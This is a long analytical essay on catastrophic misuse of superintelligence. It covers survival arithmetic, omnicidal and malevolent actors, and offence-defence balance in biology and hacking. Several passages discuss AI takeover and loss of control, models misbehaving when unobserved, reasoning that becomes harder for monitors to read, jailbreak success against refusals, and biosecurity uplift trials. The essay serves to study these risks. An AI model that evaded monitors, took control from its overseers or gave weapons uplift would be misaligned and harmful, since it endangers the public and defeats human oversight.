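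The claim that such a system would seize power faces two serious objections. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2024 that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than a moderate amount does, and that trying to get it has drawbacks. The second objection is that an advanced AI might have no single overriding goal and would instead act on a collection of habits picked up in training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a sufficiently superior system could disempower humanity with little effort, and that some goals, such as maximizing pleasure, are never finished, so more power always helps. They add that any system worth calling AGI could make plans, and would notice while planning that power is useful. They consider the takeover argument credible but unproven, which seems fairer than MIRI's near-certainty.

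The point about unfinished goals also applies to orders. An order such as "Keep me in power forever" can never be completed. A system that sincerely tried to carry it out would have reason to keep gathering resources and removing threats, and it might eventually see the holder's freedom to change his mind as one of those threats.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that human control would fail even if alignment succeeded. He defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons for thinking that people could not control a superintelligence in this way. It would be faster and better at strategy than they are, so they would lose any contest with it. Even if it were perfectly aligned, it would think too fast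 and too deeply for their control to mean much. Competition would also push companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions.

To explain the second reason, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. Clark (2025), who works at Anthropic, explains in *Import AI 435* that the staff mean well but cannot wait for her, so they find ways to work around her, and eventually the company runs itself. He finds this quite persuasive. Aguirre concludes that a superintelligence would absorb power from its makers instead of granting it to them, and that the first to build one "would not control or possess it for long if at all". He allows that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if engineers mathematically verified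 its design and expanded its abilities very gradually, but he thinks this would mean reversing current practice almost completely.

If he is right, ambitious people are competing for something they cannot keep. But misuse requires much less than meaningful control. The minister only needs the system to carry out one order, even if he doesn't understand how the disease works, can't overrule any decisions and can't shut the system down afterwards. The slow executive could also do great damage with a single instruction if her staff were loyal enough to follow it while she slept.

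Aguirre's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt the risk of permanent tyranny than the risk of mass death. A dictator has to stay in charge for decades while a much faster mind runs his country, and he may well end up as a figurehead or dead, whereas a doomsday cult needs the system to obey only once.

### Evidence that would help decide

Researchers usually test refusal by acting as users. A more informative test would give a skilled team everything a designer has, including the trained parameters, and ask it to make a model serve a mock coup. If such teams kept failing as models became more capable, refusal would look like a real protection. At present they would probably succeed, because further training easily changes a model's behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want safety evaluations to routinely cover misuse by designers and by people who steal models.

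The case for loss of control would be stronger if more capable models misbehaved more often when they believed nobody was watching, despite better training. It would be weaker if researchers could read a model's goals directly and consistently found the ones its developers intended. Models' goals may be getting harder to read. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. His team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity instead.

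Aguirre's prediction is easier to check early, because companies already give AI agents long projects. If managers can still explain and reverse what the agents did when the agents work fifty times faster, human control is more durable than he thinks. If managers approve whatever the agents propose because they cannot keep up, he is probably right about more capable systems too.

Some superintelligences could also obey while others refuse. One company might build a system that refuses to help with a massacre, while an army pays for one that would help. Armies want weapons that follow orders, and few customers want an assistant that resists them. Refusal would protect the world only if every superintelligence refused, or if the ones that refused could stop the ones that obeyed.

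## How many people would use it to destroy or dominate?

If at least some superintelligences would obey a destructive order, the danger depends on how many people could give one and how likely each of them is to do it. Almost no one would, but the danger can still be large if very many people have the technology. Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, derived a formula that combines these two quantities for engineered disease. It applies equally well to any other technology that would let one person end civilization.

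### A formula for survival

Suppose *E* people hold such a technology, and each has the same small probability *P* of triggering a catastrophe in any given year. Civilization survives the year only if none of them triggers one, which has probability (1 − *P*)^*E*, and it survives *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). Setting this equal to one half and solving for *y* gives the median survival time, by which half of all such civilizations would have ended. For small *P*, it is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years, where 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded.

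Sotos estimated *E* by counting roughly 180,000 experienced authors in genetic techniques on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. If each had a one in ten million chance per year of triggering a catastrophe, the median survival time would be about 39 years, and civilization would have a 17 percent chance of lasting a century. If the chance were one in a billion, the median would be about 3,900 years and the chance of lasting a century 98 percent. Both values of *P* are so small that it is hard to judge from ordinary experience which is closer to the truth.

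A superintelligence that anybody could use would greatly increase *E*, the number of people able to destroy civilization. If a billion people had it, and each had a one in a billion chance per year of using it that way, civilization's median survival time would be about eight months. For civilization to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, *P*, the yearly chance per person, would have to be about one in a trillion.

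The mathematician Joshua Cooper had made a similar argument earlier, also about biology. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, Cooper (2013) tried to explain why humans have found no sign of alien civilizations even though Earth seems unexceptional. He proposed that any species able to reach space will almost immediately use the computers that made spaceflight possible to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and will then destroy itself when some individual designs a disease that kills everyone.

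Sotos offers his model as an answer to the same puzzle. After 80 times the median survival time, the number of civilizations would have halved 80 times, leaving only one in 10^24. But this assumes that all civilizations have the same median. If even one in a thousand had no dangerous individuals, or had found a good defence, those would still be around. The model can explain why we see no other civilizations only if practically all of them are vulnerable, which is a strong assumption because we have never observed one.

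The same arithmetic applies to accidents. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) describes a future Earth of 10 billion people, 500 of whom have access to a "doomsday button". If each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, the chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is 99 percent. Limiting the number of people with access reduces the risk of both accidents and deliberate misuse.

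### Where the formula can mislead

Sotos's *P* is the probability of triggering a catastrophe, which is the chance that someone tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. It is therefore much smaller than the chance that someone tries. If one in ten million people tried each year but only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the median for 180,000 people would be 3,900 years instead of 39. Evidence about people's intentions helps us estimate only the chance that someone tries, because the chance of success depends on weapons and defences.

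The formula also treats people as independent, but real attackers would face the same defences and would hear about each other. A failed attack might inspire imitators, or it might frighten governments into a crackdown that prevented later attacks.

*E* and *P* would not stay constant either. With 180,000 people and a *P* of one in ten million, the risk is 1.8 percent a year. If the number of holders doubled every ten years, the median time to catastrophe would fall from 39 years to about 19. If better defences instead halved the annual risk every ten years, civilization would have roughly a three in four chance of never suffering the catastrophe, because the later risks would add little to the total.

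The least obvious problem is uncertainty about *P*. Suppose *P* is equally likely to be two in ten million for everyone or zero for everyone. If it is two in ten million, the chance of lasting a century is about 3 percent. If it is zero, survival is certain. The overall chance is the average of these, 51 percent. Putting the average value of *P*, one in ten million, into the formula gives 17 percent, a third of the correct figure.

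This happens because the chance of survival falls steeply at first as *P* rises and then levels off. If the world is probably doomed anyway, doubling the danger lowers the chance of survival by less than removing the danger would raise it. Putting a single best guess for *P* into the formula therefore gives too pessimistic an answer when the real value is uncertain and shared by everybody.

Differences between individuals have no such effect. Suppose we know that half of the 180,000 people have a *P* of two in ten million and the other half have a *P* of zero. The dangerous half would produce a total risk of 90,000 × 0.0000002, or 1.8 percent a year, and the chance of lasting a century would be 17 percent, both the same as before. The result would be almost the same if one person carried the whole risk. Once the average accounts for most people being decent, that fact doesn't improve the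 odds further, although it does mean that finding the few dangerous people would help a great deal.

Experience cannot settle the value of *P* at these levels. Suppose 180,000 people had held the relevant skills for 20 years, or 3.6 million person-years, without a catastrophe. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, that record would exclude, with 95 percent confidence, only values of *P* above about three in 3.6 million, or one in 1.2 million. Sotos's alarming value is about one-eighth of that. We would probably see two decades without a catastrophe whether the median was 39 years or 3,900.

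### People who want everyone dead

In *Agential Risks*, Émile Torres (2016) asks who would press a doomsday button if every person on Earth had one. To cause extinction on purpose, someone would have to be willing to die and want every other human dead. This excludes nearly all governments and political terrorists. North Korea's rulers want to survive, and al-Qaeda wants to change how people live. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group they expect to outlive them.

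Some religious groups have wanted mass death and others have killed themselves, but Torres found no notable group that combined the two. Members of the American cult Heaven's Gate believed that an alien spacecraft was following the comet Hale-Bopp and that they could board it by leaving their bodies. Thirty-nine of them killed themselves in March 1997 without harming anyone else.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, comes closer, but it expected people with good karma, or under its protection, to survive the third world war it foresaw. A weapon certain to kill its own members would not have served the cult's purpose, though the cult might still have used one if it had trusted its protection to work.

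Aum's record also shows that attempts at mass murder can fail. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but they had used a harmless vaccine strain, a mistake that a superintelligence would have noticed, and apparently nobody fell ill.

Lone individuals are harder to rule out than groups. Torres thinks the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would have pressed a doomsday button. They killed 13 people and then themselves, and could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria if their propane bombs had worked. Torres's claim is a guess, and hating a school doesn't imply hating humanity. But it would be rash to say that no one in such a state of mind would press the button.

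Another of Torres's cases is James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington in 2010 and demanded that people stop having babies. Torres thinks Lee would probably have used a device that sterilized everyone on Earth if he had had one. That would cause extinction without killing anybody, so some people who could never commit a massacre might be willing to use it. The number of dangerous people therefore depends partly on which methods are available, and a superintelligence could give its holder many.

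Torres originally sorted potential destroyers into five types: superintelligence itself, people with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. A later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023), sorts them by aim. Some want to kill a large part of the population, others to destroy civilization, start an apocalyptic war or cause human extinction. Sorting by aim is more useful for estimating risk because each aim has its own *P*. Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial society but not to exterminate the human race, so he should be counted among the people who would end civilization but not among those who would end humanity.

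All this suggests that the apocalyptic residual, as Bostrom calls such people, is very small, but nobody has a reliable estimate of whether it is one person in a million or one in a billion. The historical record may also be a poor guide to a world with superintelligence. Until now, a person who wanted to kill everyone needed collaborators who would stay loyal and silent for years, and most such people probably never looked for any. A superintelligence could do the work of the whole group, so the rarity of omnicidal groups would no longer protect us much from omnicidal individuals.

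A superintelligence would also give people less time to change their minds. Someone in a suicidal rage might press a button this evening but would not spend three years learning virology. The closer it came to being a real doomsday button, the more *P* would depend on people's worst moments rather than their settled plans.

The residual could also grow or shrink. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, warns against treating it as a fixed group and argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of people. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and plenty of people have survived totalitarian rule without turning against humanity. But if Ćirković is even partly right, a selfish ruler who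 used superintelligence to oppress people would also create enemies with nothing left to lose, and some of them might get hold of a superintelligence too.

### Malevolent leaders

The people who did the most harm in the twentieth century were heads of government. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao shared a personality marked by the four traits that psychologists call the "dark tetrad": Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed, and Albert Speer recalled that Hitler loved to watch the film.

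Althaus and Baumann believe that such people often rise to power, partly because they want it so much. The most dangerous are probably not the ones psychiatrists diagnose, because an impulsive psychopath tends to end up in prison, while one with good self-control can pass for a selfless visionary. Such a person can also lie on questionnaires, so Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests that nobody can cheat.

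Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm than in leaders who did good. They also acknowledge that political instability and extremist ideologies may explain the atrocities better than personality does. They answer that some powerful autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union, governed fairly well, so a leader's character must matter. That seems right, although a few selected examples cannot show how much it matters.

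In 2021 Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 16 samples of adults, about 11,500 people, and estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at around 4.5 percent. The estimate was 1.2 percent with a stricter checklist that gives more weight to criminal behaviour. The cutoff for psychopathy is somewhat arbitrary, and nearly all the people above it will never kill anyone.

Moshagen and colleagues published responses from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to a short questionnaire on the "dark factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly. Nearly 17 percent agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 percent said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would receive two.

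If a sixth of humanity really wanted to inflict suffering no matter what, daily life would look very different. Some respondents were probably joking, and agreeing with a sentence takes no effort. The statements are also about *some* people, such as an abusive parent or a hated politician, so they are almost no evidence of a wish to kill everyone. They are more relevant to domination, because a ruler who controlled a superintelligence could choose his victims, and the surveys suggest that many people have someone they would want to hurt.

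### Paying to hurt others

Economists have run experiments that give people real money and let them destroy other people's. Reason (2002) describes the best-known early one, in which groups of four started with nearly equal sums and played a computerized gambling game. During the game, two of the four received extra money, and everyone knew it. Players could then anonymously "burn" the others' money, but only by giving up some of their own.

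In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) found that most participants paid to burn other participants' money, which a purely selfish person would not do. Innovations Report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners* gives the figure as 62 percent. When the price of burning rose, the amount burned fell by a smaller proportion in most cases.

Many of these people may have been acting out of a sense of fairness, since two players had received money they hadn't earned. Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, designed a game to remove that motive. Forty students at Tilburg University earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. They were paired anonymously, and after each round either partner could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings. Doing so was free and brought no benefit. Both partners could expect to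 earn the same on average, so there was no inequality to correct.

In one version of the game, each student could see exactly what the partner had done, and only 8.5 percent of decisions were destructive. In the other version, a random process also destroyed some of the money, so a student who lost 60 cents usually could not tell whether the partner or chance was responsible. In this version, 39.4 percent of decisions were destructive, with no sign of a decline over time. In both versions, destruction jumped in the last round, when nobody could retaliate.

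Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that people get an emotional pleasure from being nasty. They acknowledge that some students may instead have wanted to finish ahead of their partners, and that others may have destroyed their partner's money first because they expected the partner to destroy theirs. With only 40 students, the exact percentages are unreliable.

The general result has held up much better than such a small study would lead one to expect. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies of this kind, with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. People destroyed some of another person's money in about 30 percent of cases, and on average they destroyed 20 percent of what they could have. They did so most often in "vendetta" games, where two players take turns stealing from each other at a cost to themselves. In those games, 60 percent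 of decisions were destructive. Karakostas and colleagues found no evidence that journals had inflated the overall figures by favouring striking results.

They also found that, in the studies most like Abbink and Sadrieh's, people destroyed less often when it cost them something, and treated outsiders worse than members of their own group. Across all the games, people destroyed less often when others were watching. People also seem to destroy more when they feel they have an excuse. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) had people play only once and pay for any destruction, and found significantly more of it when there was a chance that the other player would lose the money anyway.

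### From 80 cents to extinction

Petty spite in these games may have nothing to do with a willingness to kill everyone, so they don't show that 30 percent of people would press a doomsday button. People who cheat at cards don't generally rob banks. A student who burns 80 cents upsets a stranger at worst, and he knows that the researchers have approved the game and that his partner will go home unharmed. Killing everyone would mean killing his own family and himself.

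The experiments also cannot detect the people who matter most for the risk of extinction. If one person in a million would end the world given the chance, a collection of studies with 24,000 participants would probably include none. Even if it did include one, that person would behave the same way as thousands of others who only enjoyed burning a little money.

The *direction* of the effects might carry over to larger stakes. People do more harm when they have to give up little to do it, when nobody can trace it to them and when they can tell themselves it would have happened anyway. A superintelligence could provide all of these conditions. It could do the work while requiring little of its holder, and it could disguise an attack as an accident or a natural outbreak. A holder who believed that a rival was about to strike could use that last excuse. This doesn't give a value for *P*, but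 it is a reason not to assume that *P* will stay where it is today.

### Whether power selects or corrupts

Most people never have the kind of power a superintelligence would give, so the average person may be the wrong person to study. People who gain such power could be worse than average, either because ambitious and ruthless people compete harder for it or because power makes people worse.

Some evidence suggests that people with malevolent traits are more likely to seek or gain power. Sanz-García and colleagues found a psychopathy prevalence of 12.9 percent in samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives, almost three times the figure for the general population. In 2022, Maier and colleagues gave a short version of the dark factor questionnaire to candidates for German state parliaments, who scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on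 a five-point scale. Many candidates had not yet won office, so their scores are unlikely to all be the result of holding power. But students are younger than politicians and may differ from them in many other ways.

There is also evidence that power corrupts people. In experiments that Bendahan and colleagues published in 2015, participants acted as leaders and decided how to divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Participants who had scored as honest beforehand behaved better at first, but power corrupted them too.

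These two findings support different safeguards. If power mainly attracts the wrong people, careful screening would help a lot. If it mainly corrupts those who hold it, screening would help only for a while, and limiting each holder's power and time in charge would be more useful. Both effects appear to be real, so a plan that relies on picking trustworthy holders also needs a way to remove them later.

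One result from the money games is more hopeful. Karakostas and colleagues found that people who had received an advantage from the experimenters destroyed less of other people's money, which makes sense if much of the destruction comes from envy. Someone with the world's only superintelligence would have nobody to envy. Together with Bendahan's result, this suggests that power tempts people more to take things for themselves than to destroy for the sake of it. The stakes in both studies were small, but history suggests the same.

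### Wanting to rule

The motives for trying to rule the world are much more common than the motives for trying to end it, because a would-be ruler doesn't have to hate anyone or be ready to die. He may be greedy, afraid of what a rival will do if he hesitates, or afraid of prison if he loses the next election. He may also believe that he would govern better than anyone else. Stalin seems to have believed in communism, since he repeatedly risked prison for it before he came to power. Narcissists can be particularly good at convincing themselves that the world needs them.

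Historically, attempts to dominate have been far more common than attempts to destroy humanity. There have been hundreds of attempted coups since 1945 and many wars of conquest before that, but no government is known to have tried to exterminate humanity. Many of those who seized power were not unusually cruel, and they had supporters who thought they were doing the right thing.

Restricting superintelligence to a few people can leave everyone less safe if each of those people is far more likely to abuse it. Suppose there are five holders, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of using it to take over permanently. By the survival formula, the total risk is about 5 percent a year, and the median time before somebody succeeds is about 14 years. The median is 39 years for 180,000 biologists who each have a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilization. The risk is higher with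 five holders because each is 100,000 times more likely than a biologist to abuse what they have, while there are only 36,000 times fewer of them.

The one percent figure is invented and could easily be too high. Most leaders of established democracies have given up power when the law required it, and someone who controlled a superintelligence and was already rich, famous and secure might see little reason to risk a takeover. But a leader who knew that a coup would fail had reason to obey the law even without scruples. Courts, the prospect of a trial and the possibility that soldiers would disobey have restrained people who would not have restrained themselves, and using AI to carry out a coup could remove some of those restraints. The past behaviour of leaders therefore probably understates how many would seize power if they were confident of success.

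## Could one holder overcome everyone else's defences?

A president who wanted to use a superintelligence to seize power, or a loner who wanted to use one to kill everyone, would still have to get past other people's defences. Scholars of international relations study this problem in terms of the offence-defence balance. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) quotes a standard definition, the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". One bad holder is enough to cause a catastrophe if attack is much easier than defence, even if a million decent people have the same technology, but a thousand bad holders might all fail if defence is much easier.

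*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) mentions several meanings of "offense-defense balance", including how tempted each side is to attack, how difficult an attack is and how much damage it does. A hacker who cuts off a city's power for a day has won by some of these measures without causing an irreversible catastrophe. For misuse of superintelligence, the useful comparison is between what one holder would need to cause such a catastrophe and what everyone else would need to prevent it.

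### When extra effort helps the defender

Superintelligence could let attackers and defenders both put in far more effort. In 2019 the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied what happens when both sides invest more. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they found that in hacking, extra investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

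A simple model of software flaws shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. Each has the same chance *f* of finding any given flaw, and the defender fixes every flaw he finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that he finds and the defender misses, which average 100 × *f* × (1 − *f*). That gives him nine usable flaws if each side finds 10 percent, 25 if each finds half, nine again if each finds 90 percent, and about one if each finds 99 percent.

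However, the attacker may need only one flaw. When both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, there is still a 63 percent chance that the attacker has found at least one that the defender missed. That chance falls to about 10 percent only when both find 99.9 percent. Extra effort on both sides eventually favours the defender, but the defender must find nearly every flaw to be safe.

Two sides with similar AI would probably find many of the same flaws, which makes real defenders better off than the model suggests. But they are worse off in other ways, because programmers keep writing new software with new flaws and many users never install the fixes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if companies invest in defence. If they don't, an attacker who makes some effort has the advantage.

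Other weapons may not follow the same pattern. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found that military scenarios vary greatly, and that missiles probably favour the attacker. Superintelligence could therefore make some kinds of attack nearly impossible and others nearly unstoppable, and a bad holder could choose among them.

### One holder, one leader or many equals

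A person with the only superintelligence would face defenders who had none. If, in the model, he found 99 of the 100 flaws and they found 20, he would have about 79 left to exploit. The result that defence wins when both sides invest heavily would not apply, because only he could invest heavily. He would still need equipment and time, and if the defenders noticed early enough, they could cut the power to his data centres.

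If rivals were close behind the holder, the outcome would depend on what he could do before they caught up. A six-month lead would be as good as a monopoly if he could disable every rival project in one month, but it would help him much less if he first had to spend three years building a robot army.

Decent holders could also be in the lead. In the model, if the defenders find 99 percent of the flaws and the attacker finds 90 percent, he has on average less than one flaw to use that the defenders missed. If the percentages are swapped, he has about ten.

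Having the stronger AI does not protect defenders in every field. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that even a very capable protein-prediction AI might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. A lead may also stop mattering once AI gets close to the best possible performance in a field, because the strongest model then has little advantage over the others. Safety then depends on whether attack or defence is inherently easier.

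With many equal holders, nobody has a lead to rely on, so the outcome depends on the balance between attack and defence. Even if defence eventually gains the advantage, the world might first have to pass through the middle stage of the software model, where each side finds about half the flaws and the attacker has more to exploit than at any other stage. Later improvements in defence would not help people who had already died or permanently lost their freedom.

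### Biological weapons

Most research on AI and biological weapons examines only whether AI makes an unskilled attacker more capable, not whether it strengthens defences. The 2024 studies that found no significant effect on attackers tested much weaker models and assessed only written plans.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to teach themselves a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading language models, without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

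Access to AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). Those with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps even when they didn't finish. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made the novices less successful or more than twice as successful.

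So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The work was also easier than a real attack would be, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

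The low success rates suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle, since a chatbot cannot easily teach someone to handle living cells. Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource. But when Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they found that the models had often given bad advice. One task included a stage of decisions that people could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having passed this stage, but the new analysis counted only 29. Twelve people then finished the task, which is 21 percent of 56 but 41 percent of 29. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and they think new trials could find a bigger effect.

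AI already helps novices much more with work they can do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

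*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of such research, likewise concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Leading AI agents working alone match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer tasks that require both biology and programming.

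The remaining barrier is laboratory skill, and people disagree about how strong it is. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that it is weak, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. In Hong and colleagues' trial, only nine of 153 participants completed the core tasks in eight weeks. This is some evidence against that view, but it is weaker evidence about a patient attacker with a biology degree and a 2026 model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether a new model helped a novice plan a biological weapon more than the existing model Kimi K3 did, but it was too small to give a statistically significant answer.

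None of these trials measured how much AI helps people detect, treat or contain a disease, so they cannot show whether the balance is shifting towards attackers or defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence, cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. One study is weak evidence, but the finding is plausible because an attacker only has to release a virus once, while defenders have to notice it, develop a treatment, and manufacture and distribute billions of doses. Even if a superintelligence could design a vaccine in an hour, people would still have to wait for factories to produce it.

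### Hacking

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

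OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In tests that tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for an earlier model. Other filters and monitoring back up these refusals. But if one request in twelve gets past the model's own training, a determined attacker can keep trying. Astra's hacking skills also help defenders, and OpenAI was reporting two of the flaws Astra had found to the software's maintainers.

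In October 2026 defenders had to deal with two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) recounts that researchers found the underlying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another team used AI to show that attackers could exploit them. The team reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and spent months helping to get fixes to the largest hosting companies before the public release on 21 October.

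Some attackers tried to exploit the flaws before the public fix. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, and Whittaker suspects that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Dozens of experts told Greig that most of the published attack methods worked only under ideal laboratory conditions (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*).

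A few attacks worked. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes one on 25 October in which someone, apparently with AI's help, took over 25 servers in four countries, including three in a network linked to the US government. But the mass attacks that many had feared remained "elusive", according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

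By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because successful preparation and a false alarm both leave little damage. Whittaker attributes the limited damage partly to careful disclosure and partly to luck, since the flaws were difficult to exploit. He also reports that the PHP Foundation is short of money and receives a growing number of bug reports, while its number of contributors stays about the same. AI can find flaws even faster, but defenders benefit only if someone has time to fix them.

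Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users. In a world with many holders, the most dangerous time could become the period between writing a fix and installing it.

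### How long a lead protects defenders

If the best models belong to companies that restrict their use, defenders with access can prepare until an open-weight model catches up, a period Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls their preparation time. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months, using a different measure.

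The gap in general ability appears to be shorter. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months in May 2026, and Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best open-weight model was about three months behind. However, these estimates depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results from 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, so the true gap could be longer than those scores suggest.

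For hacking, a reasonable estimate is that defenders have four to seven months. That is enough time to repair important software if they start at once, as the PHP disclosure showed. OpenAI and Anthropic have given themselves about that long to replace the weakened encryption in their own systems, and few hospitals or water companies could move as fast.

The protection ends as soon as people can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards, and some models have few to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the model in the Firefox test, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks evaluators gave it.

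A lead of a few months could also come to matter much more. If AI eventually did a year's worth of today's research every month, a company six months ahead would be ahead by six years of research at today's pace. Its followers might take no longer to catch up than they do now, but until then the leader would have far more power over them. This would help defenders if the leader was on their side, but otherwise the leader would have close to a monopoly.

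### What carries over to a superintelligence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. It describes many unanswered questions about how to shift the balance towards safety, and warns that AI built for defence can also speed up attacks, since both sides can use a tool that finds software flaws. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also called the overall balance unclear.

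The fact that most novices fail in the laboratory is little reassurance about a superintelligence that could run the laboratory itself. Zhang and colleagues found that AI working alone often did better than novices using it, so people are already less capable than AI at some of this work. Other obstacles would probably last longer, because cells take time to grow and chemicals have to be obtained, however clever the planner is. But these delays also slow defenders, who have to start when the first patients fall ill, after the attacker has had as long as he needs to prepare.

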